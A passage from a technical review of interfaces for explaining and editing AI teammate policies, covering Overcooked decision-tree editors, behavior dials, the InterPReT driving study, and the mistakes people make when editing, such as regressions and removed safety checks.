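where the sum runs over the situations s and actions a in a separate set of recordings D. P_S(a | s) is the probability that a simple classifier, trained only on the runs in S, gives to the action the agent actually took. A classifier that always gives the right action a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one that always gives it 0.5 scores −0.69. A high score therefore means that somebody who learned only from these clips could predict the agent well elsewhere. Because there are too many possible summaries to try them all, a genetic algorithm starts with random sets of runs and repeatedly recombines the better ones.

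The test agent drove well in three lanes of a simulated four-lane highway, but in the leftmost lane it used a crude policy that repeated a single action, such as accelerating. In the main study, 160 people saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary of five runs. Then, for each of ten pairs of paused scenes, they chose the scene where they would take over. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on the five pairs that had a correct answer (p = 0.02), and were more likely to pick out the leftmost lane.

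The pilot study was less encouraging. People had to pick out the agent shown in the summary from others with different policies. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to match it with scenes that contained collisions, regardless of speeds and lane changes. A single crash can apparently distract people from everything else the clips show about a policy. A clip of the agent standing at the pot with its fourth onion could similarly distract somebody about to edit its policy.

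Every group saw a summary, so the study shows that well-chosen clips beat badly chosen ones, but not that they beat no clips. Because participants had to pick one scene from every pair, Menkes and colleagues couldn't measure how often people would stop an agent that was doing fine. They proposed two other ways of scoring summaries but left them for later experiments.

### After-Action Review for AI

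Clips and highlighted paths still leave the user to decide what to look for. The U.S. Army developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s to give soldiers structured feedback after training. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for one person assessing an agent. A facilitator first explains the rules of the review and the agent's objective. Four steps then repeat for each decision or short stretch of play, and at the end the reviewer sums up what went well, what didn't and what to do differently.

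Applied to the first version of the onion example, the repeated steps would go like this:

| Step | Question | The user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Review what was supposed to happen | What should happen next? | The user is bringing the last onion, so the agent should get a dish. |
| Identify what happened | What actually happened? | The agent went for another onion. |
| Examine why | Why did it happen that way? | The path shows that the agent's rules check its own hands and the pot, but not the partner's hands. |
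| Formalize learning | What would you change? | Before the agent gets an onion, test whether the partner already has one. |

The answer to the last question is already close to an edit. The order of the questions also helps, because the reviewer commits to an expectation before watching and gives their own explanation before seeing the agent's. A user who blamed "put it in the pot" could then look at the path and find that a different leaf had sent the agent away. In the first study, the reviewer also had to say whether they would let the agent make this whole category of decisions for them, which draws attention from one bad moment to everything else the rule controls.

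Dodge and colleagues tried the procedure in two small studies with students who watched an agent play a strategy game built on StarCraft II. Many of the 11 participants in the first study said the structure kept their thinking organised. Several also mistakenly read a long-term plan into the agent's diagram, although the agent looked only two states ahead. A user could make the same mistake with a cooking agent, which has no plan beyond its current macro-action.

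The second study, with 22 participants, compared two explanations. One showed only the value the agent gave to each possible action, and the other also showed the states the agent predicted would follow. Participants who saw the predictions made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, while the others made 20, and they could point to specific predictions that had turned out wrong. An Overcooked tree makes no predictions, so users have to rely on their own expectation in the first repeated step instead. Designers also can't count on users to explore an explanation, since 10 of the 21 participants with usable screen recordings only panned and zoomed, and so never saw more than the opening view offered.

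Khanna and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 65 strategy-game players who had never taken an AI class. All of them saw the same explanations of an agent with ten known bugs, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them noticeable. Participants who followed the procedure found 23% of the bugs on average, about three times the 8% found by the others. The paper's phrase "almost six times as likely" refers to an odds ratio. The group using the procedure also spent more time on the task, had to finish one part of the explanation before moving to the next, and could label the problems they found, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the questions themselves.

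Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the bugs. Precision, the share of problem reports that identified a real bug, was only 18%, compared with 12% without the procedure. Repeated reports of the same bug lower that figure, but if users had turned every report into an edit, many edits would probably have changed something other than a known bug. A three-leaf tree should be much easier to diagnose than this agent, whose bugs were in neural networks' predictions. But the participants only watched, so they didn't have to consider whether their own move had caused the problem, as a cook reviewing a shared round must.

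The procedure is also slow. The repeated steps took about 50 minutes per session in the first study, so a user between short cooking rounds could review only a few moments of play. Khanna and colleagues also point out that finding a fault may not be enough to fix it. If the features record only whether the pot is full, a user who has found the leaf responsible for the fourth onion still can't write a rule for a pot that needs exactly one more.

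## Interfaces for changing the policy

Interfaces for changing a policy differ in how much of the change they leave to a program. In the tree editor from the 2024 cooking experiment, the user specifies every rule and every probability. Behavior dials offer a few settings, and a trained network computes the corresponding actions. With *InterPReT*, the user types instructions and demonstrates the task, and a language model and a training algorithm build the policy from both.

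### Editing the tree by hand

Paleja and colleagues give users unlimited time to add, remove or change decision nodes and leaves, as long as no path tests more than four features. The trained trees have only two or three leaves, so most useful edits will add rules.

Take an invented tree with two leaves for an agent on Forced Coordination, where it supplies a user who cooks on the other side of the barrier:

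- Is the agent holding something?
  - Yes: place it on the counter.
  - No: get an onion (70%) or get a dish (30%).

In the first round, the soup is often ready long before a dish arrives. The user therefore replaces the "No" leaf with a decision node that tests whether the pot is full, and gives both of its leaves the old odds. The tree now has three leaves, but the agent still behaves exactly as it did before. Then the user changes the odds for a full pot:

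- Is the agent holding something?
  - Yes: place it on the counter.
  - No: is the pot full?
    - Yes: get an onion (10%) or get a dish (90%).
    - No: get an onion (70%) or get a dish (30%).

Suppose the agent picks "get a dish" with probability p each time it reaches the full-pot leaf, and that each choice is independent of the others. Let N be the expected number of choices up to and including the first dish. The agent always makes one choice, and with probability 1 − p it fetches an onion and is back where it started, so

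N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

Raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces N from 3.3 to 1.1. If each unneeded onion wastes 10 timesteps of a 200-timestep round, the average delay falls from about 23 timesteps to about 1. The chance that the agent's first three choices are all onions, which would cause a delay of at least 30 timesteps, falls from 34% to 0.1%.

The pot stays full until the user has collected the dish and taken the soup out, and in the meantime the agent will probably fetch a second dish. The user could prevent this by adding tests for whether a dish is on the counter and whether the partner is holding one. That path would then test four features, which is the limit, so on a map with two pots it would have no room for a test of the second pot.

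Even so, the editor leaves the user a lot of freedom. The user can fill in the decision nodes of a full tree in 13 × 12² × 11⁴ × 10⁸ ways, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁵, without testing the same feature twice on a path. That count doesn't include the choice of odds. Many of these trees behave identically, but the user has to find a good one by hand.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a policy tree for Cramped Room, a small Overcooked map, and then revise it branch by branch. One branch could send the agent for a dish while the pot still needed preparing. After the model changed this branch and others, the average score with a simulated partner rose from 160.0 to 186.7. This was the best version the program accepted, and no person made the edits, so the result shows only that small changes to a readable tree can raise the score.

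The 2024 system does no further training after an edit, and the path planner chooses only the agent's routes. Rules the user didn't edit therefore stay the same, which makes it easier to work out what an edit did. However, the system also doesn't adjust the old rules to suit the new one. Unlike the editor in *Editable XAI* (2026), its editor doesn't suggest improvements to the user's rules.

The tree editor suits people who can state what they want as a condition and an action. On Optional Collaboration, participants who were more familiar with decision trees improved more from round to round and scored higher in the last one. The last-round analysis pooled all five groups in the experiment, though, and of those 50 people, 20 never saw a tree and only ten could edit one. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the editor favors people who know trees. Familiarity with trees may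 partly reflect a technical background, which could help with the game in other ways.

Participants' opinions of the editor's usability ranged from good to poor. Most participants were engineering students, so people without that background might find it harder to use. Paleja and colleagues suggest natural language as an alternative for people who don't know decision trees.

### Dials for a trained network

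McDonald and Gonzalez gave users far fewer choices and didn't ask them to read any rules. Their training method, Behavior Shaping, adds bonuses and penalties for particular behaviors to the ordinary reward. In Overcooked, an agent's reward at step t is

r′ₜ = Rₜ + ω₁dₜ + ω₂oₜ + ω₃pₜ.

Here Rₜ is the shared reward, which is 1 for both cooks whenever either of them delivers a soup. The other terms depend only on what this agent does. dₜ is 1 if it delivers a soup at that step, oₜ is 1 if it puts an onion in the pot, and pₜ is 1 if it puts soup in a dish. Each is 0 otherwise. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ determine how much the agent gains or loses for each behavior.

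Suppose the agent makes a soup alone, which takes three onions, one dish and one delivery. With all weights at 0, it earns 1. With ω₂ = 1, it earns 1 + 3 = 4, so most of its reward comes from the onions. With ω₂ = −1, it earns 1 − 3 = −2, so it would do better to leave the onions to its partner, since it gets the shared reward for the soup anyway.

At the start of every training round, the program draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network receives the weights as inputs, along with its observation of the kitchen. Because the weights change between rounds, an agent that always put onions in the pot, whatever the weights, would do well in some rounds and badly in others. Training therefore teaches a single network to act differently for different weights, so someone can later choose its behavior by setting them.

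Each dial in the interface has three positions: Discourage (−1), Neutral (0) and Encourage (1). Turning a dial requires no further training. The network was trained on the values in between too, so a designer could offer a slider instead. Values far outside that range would be riskier, because only about 5% of the values drawn at random in training fall beyond −2 or 2.

Each cook gets its own random weights, so the network also trains with varied partners, including some that avoid onions and some that rush to deliver. McDonald and Gonzalez expected this variety to make it a better teammate even for people who never adjust a dial.

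### Playing with and without the dials

In one study, 59 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played with the adjustable policy and a self-play policy. The adjustable policy's weights were all set to 0, and participants saw no controls. On each of five maps, they compared the two policies twice, playing one 45-second round with each policy per comparison. Teams with the adjustable policy delivered significantly more soups on four of the maps, and participants generally preferred it on those four.

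The exception was Forced Coordination. Random weights help only if they change something that matters to the other player. On this map, only the right-hand cook can put onions in the pot, fill dishes or deliver soup, so the weights do nothing to vary the left-hand cook, who passes supplies across. A person played the left-hand cook in the experiment, so the agent on the right had trained without varied behavior from the partner it most depended on.

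The experiment suggests that a policy can be made adjustable without becoming a worse partner. However, self-play is a fairly weak standard, as Carroll and colleagues' study showed, and McDonald and Gonzalez didn't compare their policy with a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

In their other experiment, 116 people played with the same adjustable policy under three conditions. In the controllable condition, they chose the settings before each round. In the fixed condition, they could see randomly chosen settings but not change them. In the hidden condition, they couldn't see the settings. On each of two maps, people played three rounds per condition and then a tenth in whichever condition they preferred.

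This version had two dials, one for onions and one for both filling and delivering dishes, which gave nine combinations. After each of the first nine rounds, participants rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The figures below show how much higher the ratings were than in the hidden condition at the same score, and the effect of one extra soup.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
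| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the participant | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One extra soup | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the settings was enough to make the partner seem more predictable. When McDonald and Gonzalez compared the controllable and fixed conditions directly, they found no difference in predictability. Being able to choose the settings made the partner seem more effective and more enjoyable, and these effects were slightly larger than the effect of making one extra soup. These comparisons hold the score constant, so they show that people like having control, but not that it helps them make more soup.

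Participants also rated how well their partner had followed its settings. A partner that seemed to follow them got higher ratings on all three questions, and for effectiveness and enjoyment the link was stronger when participants had chosen the settings themselves. An agent that ignores the settings people choose may therefore disappoint them more than an agent with no settings. But each participant gave all their ratings right after the round, so their mood could have affected every rating.

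Most people chose the controllable partner for the tenth round. On three of the five maps, they tended to encourage one behavior and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think this suggests that people prefer a predictable partner, even if it lowers the score somewhat.

That may be right, but participants had only three rounds with the controllable partner on each map, so they could have tried at most three of the nine combinations. They also earned a bonus for every soup. Some of them probably thought dividing the work would score best and had too little experience to find out otherwise.

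The dials suit people who know how they want to divide the work but don't want to write rules. The network determines when and where to do each job. It can use details that would make a tree far too large, but the user can't see the rule it follows. The user also can't attach a condition to a setting, as in the edit from the invented tree, "Encourage dishes only when the pot is full", because a setting applies for the whole round.

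The designer also has to choose the behaviors before training. A user who wants the agent to leave onions on the central counter has no setting for it. Adding one would require writing another reward term and retraining the network, which McDonald and Gonzalez trained for 500 million steps.

### Instructions for the structure and demonstrations for the numbers

*InterPReT* lets people describe behaviors that the designer didn't list. Its test task is a simulated car race, in which the policy controls steering, gas and brake. Users type instructions such as "slow down before turns" and drive the car with a gamepad to show what they mean. They can add or remove instructions and demonstrations at any time.

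A language model, GPT-5 mini in the experiments, turns the instructions into a short program that computes the car's actions. The prompt includes a worked example from a different task, landing a simulated spacecraft. It requires the model to list the variables, describe the strategy in English, plan how each variable depends on the others, and then write the code. The plan also gives each dependence a direction and a starting value. For example, if the car points too far one way, the program should steer the other way.

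The program still contains adjustable numbers, written together as Θ. Training sets them by minimizing the total difference between the user's actions and the program's:

Σ ‖ a − π(s; Θ) ‖.

The sum runs over every recorded situation s and the action a that the user took there, and π(s; Θ) is the action the program would have taken in s.

A rule for holding a steady speed shows how the work divides. The program could set the gas to

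gas = k(v* − v),

where v is the current speed, v* is the desired speed and k determines how strongly the car reacts. If v* is 60, k is 0.01 and the car is going at 40, the gas is 0.2. The instruction determines that the program compares two speeds. The demonstrations determine v* and k, so the user doesn't have to know either number. In the tree editor, by contrast, the user had to choose 90% for the dish.

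The interface then shows the English description of the strategy, and the user can watch the car drive from any starting position. Some participants used this description to make quite precise edits. In one description, the car aimed for a speed of 25 when a sharp corner was close ("border=1") and 85 when there was no corner nearby. The user replied that the car should go at full speed whenever border was below 0.4, and the new program contained exactly that threshold. People can learn the policy's terms from a summary and use them to change a particular rule, without reading or writing code.

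Most instructions are much vaguer, and the language model must fill in the rest. For example, "Stay within the grey track" gives no rule for steering. Zhu (2026), in *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, measured part of the model's contribution with an earlier version of the method, which used a detailed description from an expert. In the spacecraft task with ten demonstrations, policies landed successfully 89% of the time when training began from the language model's guesses for the starting values and 70% when it began from random values. When a researcher wrote the program from the same description, the success rate was 88%, so the language model turned the description into code about as well as the researcher did.

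But a sensible program can still learn the wrong thing. In a pilot test, Zhu found that the language model had added a connection between steering and how fast the car was rotating, which was meant to stop the car from wobbling by steering against the rotation. In the demonstrations, however, people going round a bend steered in the same direction as the car was rotating. Training therefore reversed the connection, and the car wobbled more. A user would have seen the wobble, but to find its cause they would have had to work out how the program and the demonstrations interacted.

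Even a correct program can't go beyond what the demonstrations contain. If the user types "go fast" but drives slowly, the policy learns that slow speed as "fast". The instruction "go faster than I did" doesn't work, because the method only imitates.

A new instruction can also affect more than the user intended. The language model writes a new program from the full list of instructions instead of revising the old one, and training then refits all the program's numbers. A request about corners could therefore change how the car behaves on a straight road. The tree editor avoids this problem because it changes only the rules the user edits.

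### The driving study

*InterPReT* reports a study of 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Half could give both instructions and demonstrations, while the rest could give only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. The study excluded a further participant, whose car was slower than one that only steered left.

Participants first practiced driving on random tracks. They then taught the agent on a single track, with as many attempts as they liked, and tested it at least four times before stopping. They were paid $15, plus up to $5 depending on how fast their agent drove on that track. Speed was measured as the amount of track covered divided by the time taken, with a limit of 40 seconds.

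The agents in the instruction group averaged 51.5 from an ordinary start on the training track, and those in the demonstration group averaged 49.6. The researchers then ran every agent on ten new tracks, from unusual starting positions on the training track, and with random disturbances to its controls. The table shows how much faster the agents in the instruction group were. The interval in the first row was calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

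| Test | Difference in speed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training track, ordinary start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 |
| New tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Training track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Training track, disturbed controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The instruction group did significantly better in all three harder tests. This makes sense if the instructions directed training towards features that matter everywhere, such as the car's position on the road. However, the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the study doesn't establish that the advantage was larger in unfamiliar conditions than on the ordinary track. The researchers report that the groups performed equivalently on the ordinary track, but their test counted any difference smaller than 9 as equivalent. By that standard, the gains on new tracks and from unusual starts would also be too small to matter.

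To check which part of the method helped, the researchers used the instruction group's data to train two alternatives. One had a program that the language model wrote without any user instructions. The other used the instructions only to pick out features for an ordinary network. Both drove more slowly than the full method's agents in every test. The comparison somewhat favors the full method, because participants chose their demonstrations in response to its agents' mistakes. Still, the results suggest that people's instructions contributed something the language model couldn't supply alone.

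The instruction group also needed less driving data. The paper reports averages of 5,455 "demonstrations" for that group and 9,699 for the other, but these are almost certainly recorded timesteps, since nobody could complete thousands of drives in about half an hour. At 25 timesteps per second, they come to about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving. The instructions didn't save time overall. Sessions averaged 36 minutes in the instruction group and 28 in the other, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

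Both groups gave the system an average usability score of 27.8, but the paper doesn't state the scale. On the questionnaire's usual scale from 0 to 100, this would be very poor. It may instead be the raw total out of 40, which would convert to about 69 out of 100.

The researchers conclude that typing instructions made the system no less usable and give a p-value of 0.0235. Their test statistic, t = 0.059, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.48, so the test doesn't support the conclusion. The averages do offer some support. Given the published spread of scores, the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 2 points.

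Participants didn't fully recognize how much the instructions had helped their agents. The instruction group had higher expectations than the other group for the training track, but the two groups' expectations for new tracks didn't differ significantly. Yet new tracks were one of the settings where the instruction group's agents did better. People evidently can't judge from a few test drives on a familiar track how their agent will perform on others.

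The study tests teaching a car that drives alone, so no teammate has to adjust to the new policy. To demonstrate a cooking partner's job, the user would have to play the agent's part while somebody else played the user's, and that person might cook quite differently from the user. Zhu expects the method to struggle when people can't put the necessary knowledge into words. Zhu's example is moving among other people, and getting past a partner in a narrow kitchen is a similar skill. The program works only from the current situation, so "take turns with me" is impossible here, as it is in the cooking tree.

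The language model writes the driving policy as a program but does not drive, so the finished program is fixed and anyone who reads code can inspect it. Agents that a language model controls directly through text instructions have no such program.

### Choosing an interface

No study has compared these interfaces on the same task, so a designer has to choose by the kind of change users are likely to want. The tree editor best suits a request like "bring me a dish when the pot is full", because the user can enter the condition directly and see that it is there. Dials are better for "you do the onions and I'll deliver", which would take several tree edits to express. Instructions with demonstrations best suit skills that depend on continuous quantities, such as speed or distance, where people know roughly what they want but not the numbers. A kitchen with yes-or-no features and a path planner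 has few such quantities to learn.

| | Tree editor | Behavior dials | *InterPReT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can express | Rules that test up to four of 13 features, with any odds for the available macro-actions | Nine combinations of two behaviors, each set for a whole round | Strategies that the user can describe and a program can compute from the current situation |
| Skill required | Reading and building decision trees | Knowing how to divide the work | Describing the strategy and performing the task reasonably well |
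| Predictability of the result | The agent follows the new rule exactly, but its effect on the team may be surprising | The general direction is clear, but the rule behind each action stays hidden | Low before testing, since a new instruction can change the whole program |
| Evidence | Ten people edited a partner's tree and played four rounds on each of two maps | 59 people played without controls, and 116 compared controllable, fixed and hidden settings | 34 people taught a car to drive, 17 of them with instructions, and none shared a task with it |

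## Errors that people introduce when they edit

An editor that changes exactly what the user specifies also carries out the user's mistakes. Six kinds of mistake matter for a teammate's policy: rules that never fire or that undo each other, fixes for one incident that cause problems in other situations, badly chosen numbers, the loss of useful learned behavior, patches that pile up, and changes that both partners make at the same time.

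Most of the evidence comes from people who edited something other than an agent's teamwork policy, such as text classifiers, news profiles and decisions about a shop's stock. None of those systems involved a partner who would react to the edit seconds later.

### Rules that never fire and rules that undo each other

In a decision tree, every observation leads to exactly one leaf, so two leaves can't specify conflicting actions. But a user can still write a rule that never applies. Suppose they test whether the agent is holding an onion and then, under "yes", whether it is holding a dish. A cook can carry only one thing, so no observation ever reaches the second "yes". Pruning that checks the range of one feature at a time misses this, because each test can go either way on its own. After such an edit the agent plays exactly as before, and a user who doesn't know why may write the same rule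 again somewhere else.

Rules can also conflict over time. Take an invented agent that can pick onions up from the counter:

- Is the agent holding an onion?
  - Yes: place it on the counter.
  - No: is there an onion on the counter?
    - Yes: pick it up.
    - No: get a new onion.

One rule has the agent place onions on the counter for its partner, and another has it pick up a nearby onion to save a walk. Together, the two rules make the agent pick up and put down the same onion until the partner takes it. The tree has no memory, so it can't detect the repetition.

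Loops like this also occur in home automation, where people write trigger-action rules such as "if the front door opens, turn on the hall light". *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) identified ten classes of bug in such rules and asked 153 people to predict what ready-made rules would do. For most classes, their predictions were less accurate when the rules contained the bug. The participants didn't write the rules, so the study shows that people overlook such bugs, but it doesn't measure how often people create them. Some of the bugs also require several rules to fire at once, which can't happen in a tree.

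### Repairing the incident one remembers

The user who saw the agent stuck at the pot with a fourth onion changed a leaf that also controlled every useful delivery. Software engineers call the result a regression, a case that the program handled well before a change and handles badly after it. Regressions are likely here because an edited leaf applies to all the situations that lead to it. If the partner plays as before, the expected score changes by

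Σₒ n(o) [ Q(o, new) − Q(o, old) ].

The sum runs over the situations o that share the leaf, and n(o) is the average number of times per round that the edited agent meets each one. Q(o, a) is the agent's expected score from that point on if it takes action a and then follows its old policy. Suppose the agent reaches the leaf six times a round. The new action gains 10 points in the situation the user remembers and loses 3 points in each of the other five. The edit therefore lowers the score by 5 points a round, even though it fixes the incident that prompted it.

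Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people improve a model step by step in response to what is on the screen. *Orbit* (2024), a paper on designing ranking systems, describes the local decision pitfall as over-generalizing from a single observation. In the main experiment by Wu and colleagues, 25 people with some training in machine learning worked on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each person saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the program should keep using each word as evidence. The interface showed the program's F1 score with and without the word on a development set of 100 reviews. F1 combines the share of the program's positive classifications that are correct with the share of positive reviews it finds.

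Participants removed about half of the words. The researchers then tested the edited programs on 2,500 reviews that were not used in the editing.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 100 reviews behind the displayed scores | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| F1 on the 2,500 other reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The gain on the development set is roughly equivalent to judging four more of the 100 reviews correctly. The drop on the other reviews wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23), so the experiment doesn't establish that editing made the programs worse. But the improvement that participants saw didn't extend to new reviews. Even when a participant's program ended up better, its score went up and down along the way.

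*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) describes a related problem. When people see a model's training data, their advice can repeat accidental patterns in it, and the model then counts the same evidence twice.

A cook judging an edit by the next round has far less to go on than 100 reviews. On Optional Collaboration, a single-ingredient soup that reaches the serving counter just before the end of the round adds 30 points, and one that arrives just after adds nothing. Suppose round scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20, and the user keeps an edit whenever the next round scores higher than the last. For an edit that lowers the average by 10 points, the probability of keeping it is

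Φ( −10 / (20√2) ) ≈ 0.36,

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The user would keep more than a third of such edits and believe that each had helped.

Working from single incidents may still be no worse than other ways of editing. Wu and colleagues also simulated users in 97,200 runs across three collections of texts. One kind of simulated user took the worst misjudged document, changed the words responsible until the program judged it correctly, and then kept or discarded the whole set of changes based on results on the development set. The researchers expected this strategy to do the most harm, but on average it had no significant effect. Neither did deleting words or replacing them with longer phrases. However, the simulated user checked every repair against at least 100 documents, while a cook who goes straight into the next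 round doesn't check the repair at all.

### Numbers the user has to guess

The tests in the cooking tree have yes-or-no answers, so the numbers users choose are the probabilities in the leaves. In the earlier example of an agent supplying dishes, unneeded onions waste about 1 timestep on average when the probability of "get a dish" is 0.9, 10 when it is 0.5 and 90 when it is 0.1. Setting this probability slightly too low wastes almost no time, but setting it very low wastes nearly half of the round.

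When features measure distance or temperature, users also have to choose thresholds. Signs of a badly chosen threshold include a rule that fires almost always or almost never, an agent that switches back and forth between two actions near the threshold, and a user who keeps adjusting the threshold slightly after every round.

*Editable XAI* reports a study of how people edit decision rules. The researchers ran it before designing their own editor, CoExplain, and recruited 14 people aged 20 to 29 from a university. In a one-hour video call, each participant wrote and edited rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease while thinking aloud. Participants received a guideline rule for each task as background knowledge, and the editor showed the accuracy of their current rule.

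Participants' most frequent requests included help with choosing thresholds. One participant knew that people without a degree can have well-paid jobs but did not know which age to use as a cut-off. Another wanted to know the normal resting blood pressure. Participants generally wanted to keep the structure of their rules and get advice on the numbers. Without advice, they often tried several values around their first guess to see whether the accuracy rose.

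A cook can watch what a threshold does in play, which is an advantage over these participants, since few students have seen what a blood pressure of 150 does to a heart. But the participants got an accuracy figure immediately after each change, while a cook has to play a round to see the effect. People may find it harder to set odds than to write simple rules. Wu and colleagues limited their experiments to keeping or removing words because earlier research had found that people are poor at giving features numerical weights.

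### Losing behavior that training had found

Before any editing, the same supplying agent chooses at random between onions and dishes when its hands are empty. The user may see this as indecision and change the leaf to "get an onion". The agent then stops bringing dishes, which the user can't reach from their side of the barrier, so no soup leaves the pot. This mistake is easy to notice because deliveries stop altogether. If an edit removes a behavior that matters only once every few rounds, the user may never connect the occasional failure with the edit.

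People are especially likely to remove a rule that makes no sense to them. In the 14-person study, most participants preferred rules that followed their own reasoning over the more accurate guideline rules. One of them said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. The task encouraged this to some extent, since the researchers had asked for rules that were accurate and that participants could understand and agree with.

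A participant in a later experiment in the same paper, who could read the AI's rules but not change them, complained that having more bedrooms lowered a house's predicted price when "logically it should be high". But the rule may well have been right, because if two houses have the same living area, the one with more bedrooms has smaller rooms. A person with an editor could have changed the rule in seconds and might have made the predictions worse.

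That experiment had 43 participants, and the 14 people from the first study appear to be its group that edited by hand, since the labels and numbers match. On data like the AI's training data, that group's final rules were 59.8% accurate, compared with 78.9% for the AI that nobody could edit. The gap is partly a result of the design, because the researchers created a disagreement between people and the AI by training the AI on one part of the data and taking the participants' guideline rules from another.

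Wu and colleagues measured how much people trust their own judgment over a score. They showed 100 online workers invented scores for an imaginary program, and some of the scores contradicted common sense. For example, the program appeared to get far worse when it used the word "amazing". In a statistical model of the workers' decisions, the emotional strength of a word counted about three times as much as the change in score. The ratio was about the same for the 25 people with machine-learning training, who saw real scores. They rated the importance of the scores low, at 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5.

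The better a policy already is, the more an edit can harm it. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, editing slightly improved models that had 500 documents for training and checking, but slightly worsened models that had 5,000. The benefit with little data is uncertain, because the 25 real participants also worked with 500 reviews each, and their edits did not improve performance on new reviews.

Similar results appear in research on news recommendation. Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), cite a 2004 study by Waern in which people's edits improved poor profiles of their interests but typically harmed good ones. Waern's participants saw the effect of an edit only after a delay. Ahn and colleagues thought that immediate feedback would let people learn from their mistakes, so they built a system that updated its recommendations after every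 change.

Ten graduate students used a system that recommended articles to collect material for reports on school security and on food contamination. The system built a profile of keywords from the articles each student read. For one topic, the student could see the profile and add or remove keywords, and for the other, the profile was hidden. Of the articles that students collected, 75% were relevant when they could edit the profile and 87% when they couldn't. The system's recommendations were also significantly worse with the editable profile.

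Students who edited more got worse recommendations. On the topic of school security, two students did not edit their profiles, and on average 94% and 100% of their top 20 recommendations were relevant. For a student who removed 15 keywords and added one, the figure was 30%. Ahn and colleagues estimate that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one, but they base this on five students per topic. Poor recommendations may also have led students to edit more. The comparison between editable and hidden profiles avoids that problem because the researchers assigned the versions at random. In *NewsMe*, a study of another news system with editable profiles, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky also advise caution, though one of them also worked on the study by Ahn and colleagues.

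Removing a leaf from a cooking tree is probably riskier than removing a keyword from a news profile. A profile has up to 100 keywords per topic, and several may point to the same story, while a tree with three leaves has no such redundancy. But a cook can read all three leaves before deciding, and the trained tree from the 2024 experiment was far from perfect, so a bad edit could do less damage to it than to a well-trained model.

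### Removing a precaution

Suppose a kitchen robot waits until its partner's hands are clear before it lifts a hot pot. The wait takes three seconds each time and has kept anyone from being burned. After a round, the user remembers the robot standing idle and deletes the check for clear hands. The next round goes faster, the score rises, and nothing bad happens.

Everything the user can observe supports this edit. If it creates a 2% chance of a burn in each round, the chance of four rounds without a burn is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, and the chance of 50 rounds without one is still about 36%. The user therefore sees no sign that the edit was a mistake until somebody is hurt, whereas they would notice a missing dish within one round.

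The tree doesn't show why a test is there. Training may have produced it after thousands of simulated collisions, or a designer may have added it by hand because the reward didn't account for collisions. It could also be useless, learned from a clumsy training partner. The user would be right to delete it in that last case, but can't tell from the tree which case applies.

This kind of error can't show up in the cooking experiments, because no one gets hurt in Overcooked. The closest case in the driving study is the user who told the car to go at full speed whenever its number for a nearby corner was below 0.4. A limit in the wrong place slows the car somewhat in a simulated race, but in a real car the same instruction would loosen a safety rule, and lap times would improve until the car crashed.

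### Patches on patches

Each new test adds one leaf to a tree, so a tree that starts with two leaves reaches the 2024 editor's limit of 16 after 14 additions. The hand-editing group in *Editable XAI* made about 14 changes per task over three or four rounds. Not all of these were additions, but the figure suggests that users could fill a small tree quite quickly.

The tree gets harder to understand when users attach each patch to the branch where an incident happened. In a kitchen with two pots, a user might notice a surplus dish at the left pot and add a test there for whether the partner is already holding one. The branch for the right pot still lacks the test, so the agent may keep bringing surplus dishes to that pot. Several rounds later, the user may not remember why the branches differ. A typical sign of this problem is that the user can explain a rule only by describing the round that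 led to it. When the tree is full, the user also has to delete an old patch to add a new one, which may bring back the incident the old patch was meant to fix.

In the 14-person study, most participants revised their rules over several rounds, moving thresholds and adding features. They found this tedious and often failed to reach an accuracy they were happy with. One gave up her rules after four rounds to try a different set, and two others rebuilt theirs late. In the 43-person experiment, the number of editing rounds did not significantly affect accuracy on the kind of data the AI had learned from.

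These results suggest that patching soon stops helping, but they don't show that people lose track of their own patches. People who edited by hand predicted the resulting AI's decisions better than people who could only read its rules. Before seeing the explanation for a case, the editors were right 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the task, and the readers were right 61% to 67% of the time. But the editors had written the rules within the previous hour, and no tree had more than 16 leaves. *Editable XAI* mentions that large expert systems, which also consist of explicit rules, became hard for people to manage. A cooking agent that several people have edited over many weeks would be closer to that case.

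### When both partners change at once

Suppose the user and the agent both fetch onions in the first round and nobody brings a dish. The user edits the agent to fetch dishes. In the next round, the user remembers that dishes were missing and fetches one too. Either change alone would have solved the problem, but together they leave the team with two dishes and no onions.

In this scheme, the user at least knows what they have changed in the agent. If the agent also revises its own policy between rounds without telling the user, neither side can take the other's change into account. Let each switch jobs with probability q, independently of the other. They end up doing the same job again if both switch or neither does, which has probability

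q² + (1 − q)².

This is at least one half for any q. With q = 0.9, when both are likely to try to fix the problem, it is 0.82.

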